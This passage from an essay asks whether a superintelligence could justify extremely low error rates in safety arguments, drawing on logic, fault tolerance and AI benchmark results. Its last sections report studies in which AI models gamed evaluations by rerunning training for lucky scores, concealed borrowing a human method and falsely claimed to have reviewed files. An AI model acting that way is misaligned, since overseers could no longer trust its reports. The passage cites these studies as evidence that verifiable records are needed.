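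If the only worry is that the two lines of evidence overlap, this is too pessimistic. Even with complete overlap, the testing would still justify 95% confidence, so the combined figure should be at least 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. More than half of the remaining doubt still comes from the chance of overlap. For a superintelligence to get its doubt down to one in a billion with two derivations, each could have about a 1 in 30,000 chance of being wrong, but the chance that they weren't independent would also have to be about 1 in 30,000.

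Bloomfield and Rushby also give a formula for overall risk with the same form as the one Ord and colleagues applied to colliders. They cite an International Atomic Energy Agency publication on nuclear plant software, so engineers have reached the same correction in their own field. They stress that the numbers are judgements, and give the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a warning. Engineers worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty.

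### Arguments about arguments

Ord and colleagues accept that an argument can allow for a mistake in one of its parts, for example by proving the same point in two ways. Only a higher-level argument can allow for a flaw in the whole, and it might be flawed too. This apparent regress need not prevent anyone from justifying an error rate, because the effect of the higher levels can be limited.

In the earlier example, argument B had a one-in-a-million chance of being mistaken, in which case the safety argument had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, so the justified figure was about 10⁻⁹. But B's one-in-a-million figure also needs support, so suppose it comes from argument C, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being mistaken. If C is mistaken, B has a 1-in-100 chance of being mistaken. B's overall chance of being mistaken is then

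0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

This raises the justified chance that the safety argument is wrong to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

Suppose that C's 1-in-1,000 figure comes from argument D, which has a 1-in-100 chance of being mistaken, and that C has a 1-in-10 chance of being mistaken if D is. The justified figure for the safety argument rises again, but only to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁸. Even if D were certain to be mistaken, the figure would be at most about 10⁻⁶.

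In this example, a reasoner can stop after a few levels and still have a small justified error rate. But the result depends on fallback figures such as 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, which have to come from rough experience or judgement. The multiplication also assumes that a blind spot that undermines the safety argument doesn't also undermine B and C, which a superintelligence couldn't take for granted if it wrote all of them.

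### What Gödel and Löb proved

A superintelligence might try to end the regress by proving that its own reasoning is reliable, but two theorems of mathematical logic limit what it could prove. They apply to formal systems that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. Such a system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The main steps are:

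1. Give every statement and every proof a number. Claims about what the system can prove then become claims about whole numbers, which the system can express.
2. Construct a statement G that means "this system has no proof of G".
3. Suppose the system had a proof of G. It could check that proof, and so prove that a proof of G exists. This contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G.
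4. The system can carry out the reasoning in step 3 itself. It can therefore prove "if this system is consistent, it has no proof of G", which amounts to "if this system is consistent, G is true".
5. If the system could also prove that it is consistent, it could combine the two results into a proof of G. By step 3, it would then be inconsistent.

Martin Löb's 1955 theorem is about whether a system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. Suppose a system can prove "if this system has a proof of S, then S is true", where S is some statement. Löb showed that the system can then prove S.

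His result follows from Gödel's. If we add "S is false" to the system as an extra axiom, the enlarged system can prove that the original system has no proof of S, since otherwise S would be true. But adding "S is false" causes a contradiction only if the original system can prove S. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. So the original system can prove S.

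Let S be the statement that an experiment is harmless. A superintelligence that reasons within one formal system cannot prove in that system that any proof of S would be correct, unless S is already provable there. It therefore cannot guarantee that its proofs of harmlessness are correct in general before looking at each case.

The theorems do not stop a superintelligence from proving S directly, or from proving the system's consistency in a different system. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic in 1936 using a principle that cannot be proved within arithmetic. The proof that Lean's con-leche kernel never accepts a contradiction likewise assumes that set theory is consistent. Each such proof moves some of the doubt to the system used for the proof.

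Gödel's and Löb's theorems also do not rule out high justified confidence. Mathematicians have good reasons to believe that arithmetic is consistent, including their understanding of its axioms and the fact that generations of users have found no contradiction. A proof of consistency from within arithmetic would add nothing to these reasons, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. The theorems therefore do not set a minimum chance of error, and they have no bearing on whether the laws of physics in a safety argument are true.

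### Random hardware faults

Every computer occasionally makes a random error, but a superintelligence could make the effect of such errors as small as it needed. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by repeating each operation and taking a majority vote. If each copy of a calculation has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a random error, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million with three copies, 35 times in a trillion with seven, and less than once in a quadrillion with eleven. The part that counts the votes can also fail, so von Neumann repeated the voting as well. His method works as long as each part fails rarely enough.

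The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, so random faults do not set the limit on a superintelligence's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this approach does not account for design faults, which every copy would share.

### The record of present systems

Current AI systems calculate extremely well. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics whose answers are hard to guess. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and other tools, answered 49 correctly.

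One mistake in 50 is an error rate of 2%, which is 20 million times one in a billion. With so few problems, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 9%, and it would have been about 6% even with a perfect score. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once.

Several of Astra's other answers were first marked wrong, but turned out to be right once the experts corrected subtle errors in their own solutions. The original answer key therefore had more mistakes than Astra's answers did. Any mistake that Astra and an expert shared would have gone unnoticed.

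The main obstacle to a test with three billion problems would be getting the correct answers. Astra's runs cost about $2.30 per problem, so the whole test would cost about $7 billion, which the ruler of the world could afford. However, human experts would need about 12 million working years to write the solutions, at a day per problem. A proof checker could mark mathematical problems much more cheaply, but those problems would not test whether the physics was right.

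The problem that Astra missed asked for an equation that produces a given curve. No other system solved it. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the wording of the question, so the failure is weak evidence of anything. But working backwards from data to an equation is closer to discovering a missing law than calculating from a known law is.

Astra's mistakes without web access are more worrying for a safety argument. It got 46 of the 50 problems right, but wrongly rejected two of the other four as impossible. A safety argument is also a claim that something is impossible or nearly impossible, so the same kind of mistake could make a dangerous experiment look safe.

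AI systems have also found mistakes that human experts missed. HAWK is a method for signing digital messages, meant to resist quantum computers. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and at a Dutch research institute, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The case for HAWK's security resembled a safety argument, because it had to cover attacks that nobody had thought of. HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Then Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found a better attack in about 60 hours.

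Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, that uses a symmetry earlier researchers had not exploited. The attack reduces the estimated work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Surviving two years of review was therefore much weaker evidence of HAWK's security than it seemed. A superintelligence could find similar faults in human safety arguments, but even if it found none in its own work, a better reasoner might.

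During the model's work on HAWK, one of its agents also rejected the central idea as infeasible, and another then made it work. When Anthropic's researchers asked the model to improve attacks on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, it first insisted that this was impossible. After a researcher told it to look for original ideas, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. These cases show that capable systems can judge a problem impossible even when they are able to solve it, but they don't provide an error rate.

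The HAWK attack was easier to check than the AES attack, because researchers could run it and see that it worked. The AES attack would need far too much data to run, so they had to check the reasoning. The model had found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers, who were not experts in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The safety argument for a doomsday experiment is more like the AES attack, because running the experiment is not an acceptable way to check the argument.

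An error rate calculated from a system's own records is reliable only if the system keeps them honestly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, although their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Astra, which did so well in physics, later got the highest score by adapting the human method, apparently from memory, without disclosing that it had done so.

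AI systems also report checks they have not made. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 AI agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent did not open every file, and in about four-fifths of those runs it did not tell the user. More than half of all the reports were therefore misleading about how much the agent had checked. In the runs with misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

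In both studies, people discovered the problem by comparing the systems' reports with records of what the systems had done. A superintelligent ruler would need a similar record, which the part of it making the safety argument could not alter, and a checker able to understand that record. Otherwise, the ruler might count unchecked trials as successes or leave out its failures, and the 3/n rule would then give too low an upper limit on its error rate.

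AI systems are improving quickly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Better systems need larger tests, because 50 problems cannot distinguish an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from one in a billion. If the error rate on problems like those in *TheoPhysEval* halved every six months, it would take about 12 years to fall from 2% to one in a billion. Nobody has shown that it will fall so steadily. Even if it did, systems would mainly be getting better at calculating the consequences of theories that physicists already have.
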